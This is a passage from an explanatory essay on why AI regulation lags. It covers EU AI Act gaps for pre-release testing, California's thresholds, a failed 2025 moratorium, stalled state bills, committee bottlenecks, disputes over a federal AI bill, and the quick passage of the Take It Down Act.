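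The EU's rules had a similar gap. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model's release, so the breach fell into what Parekh calls a grey zone. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post, Yicai reported.

Fast progress explains little of this. Legislators in 2025 could easily have included "unauthorised access to another organisation's computers" in the definition, because people have been committing that offence for decades. They set the threshold too high, and that mistake would have emerged eventually even if the technology had advanced more slowly.

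### Delay that faster procedure would not cure

People who want faster government often blame procedure, such as committees, consultations and waiting periods, and it does cause some of the delay. Europe's missing standards are a fairly clear example, since the EU had already decided what it wanted but the bodies writing the details didn't finish. California's threshold is another, because a department with the expertise to recommend a new number must wait for the legislature to adopt it. An agile regulator would help in both cases.

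Disagreement accounts for much of the rest. When EU negotiators fought over general-purpose models in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Emborg notes that AI companies had lobbied to keep their models out of the Act altogether. A faster timetable would have forced an earlier decision, but that decision might well have favored the companies.

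The 2025 moratorium is an even better example, because its supporters had already found a faster procedure by putting it in a bill that needed only 51 Senate votes. The Senate rejected it almost unanimously. Similarly, a Florida AI bill passed the state Senate with support from both parties but stalled in the House, where Republicans were divided over whether states should regulate AI. When legislators returned for a special session in April 2026, *The Framework Newsletter 4.28.2026* (2026) noted that the session added urgency but didn't resolve the split.

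Committees make it hard to tell procedural delay from opposition. When a chair never schedules a vote on a bill, the records show a procedural delay, but the chair may oppose the bill and prefer not to say so. Khan, Rushdi and Akengin recommend creating committees that specialise in AI, so that bills no longer stall in unsuitable ones. The later study of state bills, which shares several authors with theirs, casts some doubt on that recommendation because it found that referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote. Once a bill reached the floor, support from both parties mattered most.

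Both industry and consumer groups objected to this year's federal AI bill. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the technology industry group NetChoice said the bill's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose companies' trade secrets. The consumer group Public Citizen said the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. Any change that satisfied one group would probably upset the other. In September, the chairman of the House committee responsible said a vote on AI legislation would probably not come until 2027, according to Parekh.

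Congress can be quick when its members agree. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made by AI. Senators reintroduced it in January 2025, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May. The same committees and chambers have produced no law on frontier models. The Act moved quickly because hardly anyone wanted to argue against it, whereas people who have thought hard about frontier models still disagree about how dangerous they are and who should control them.
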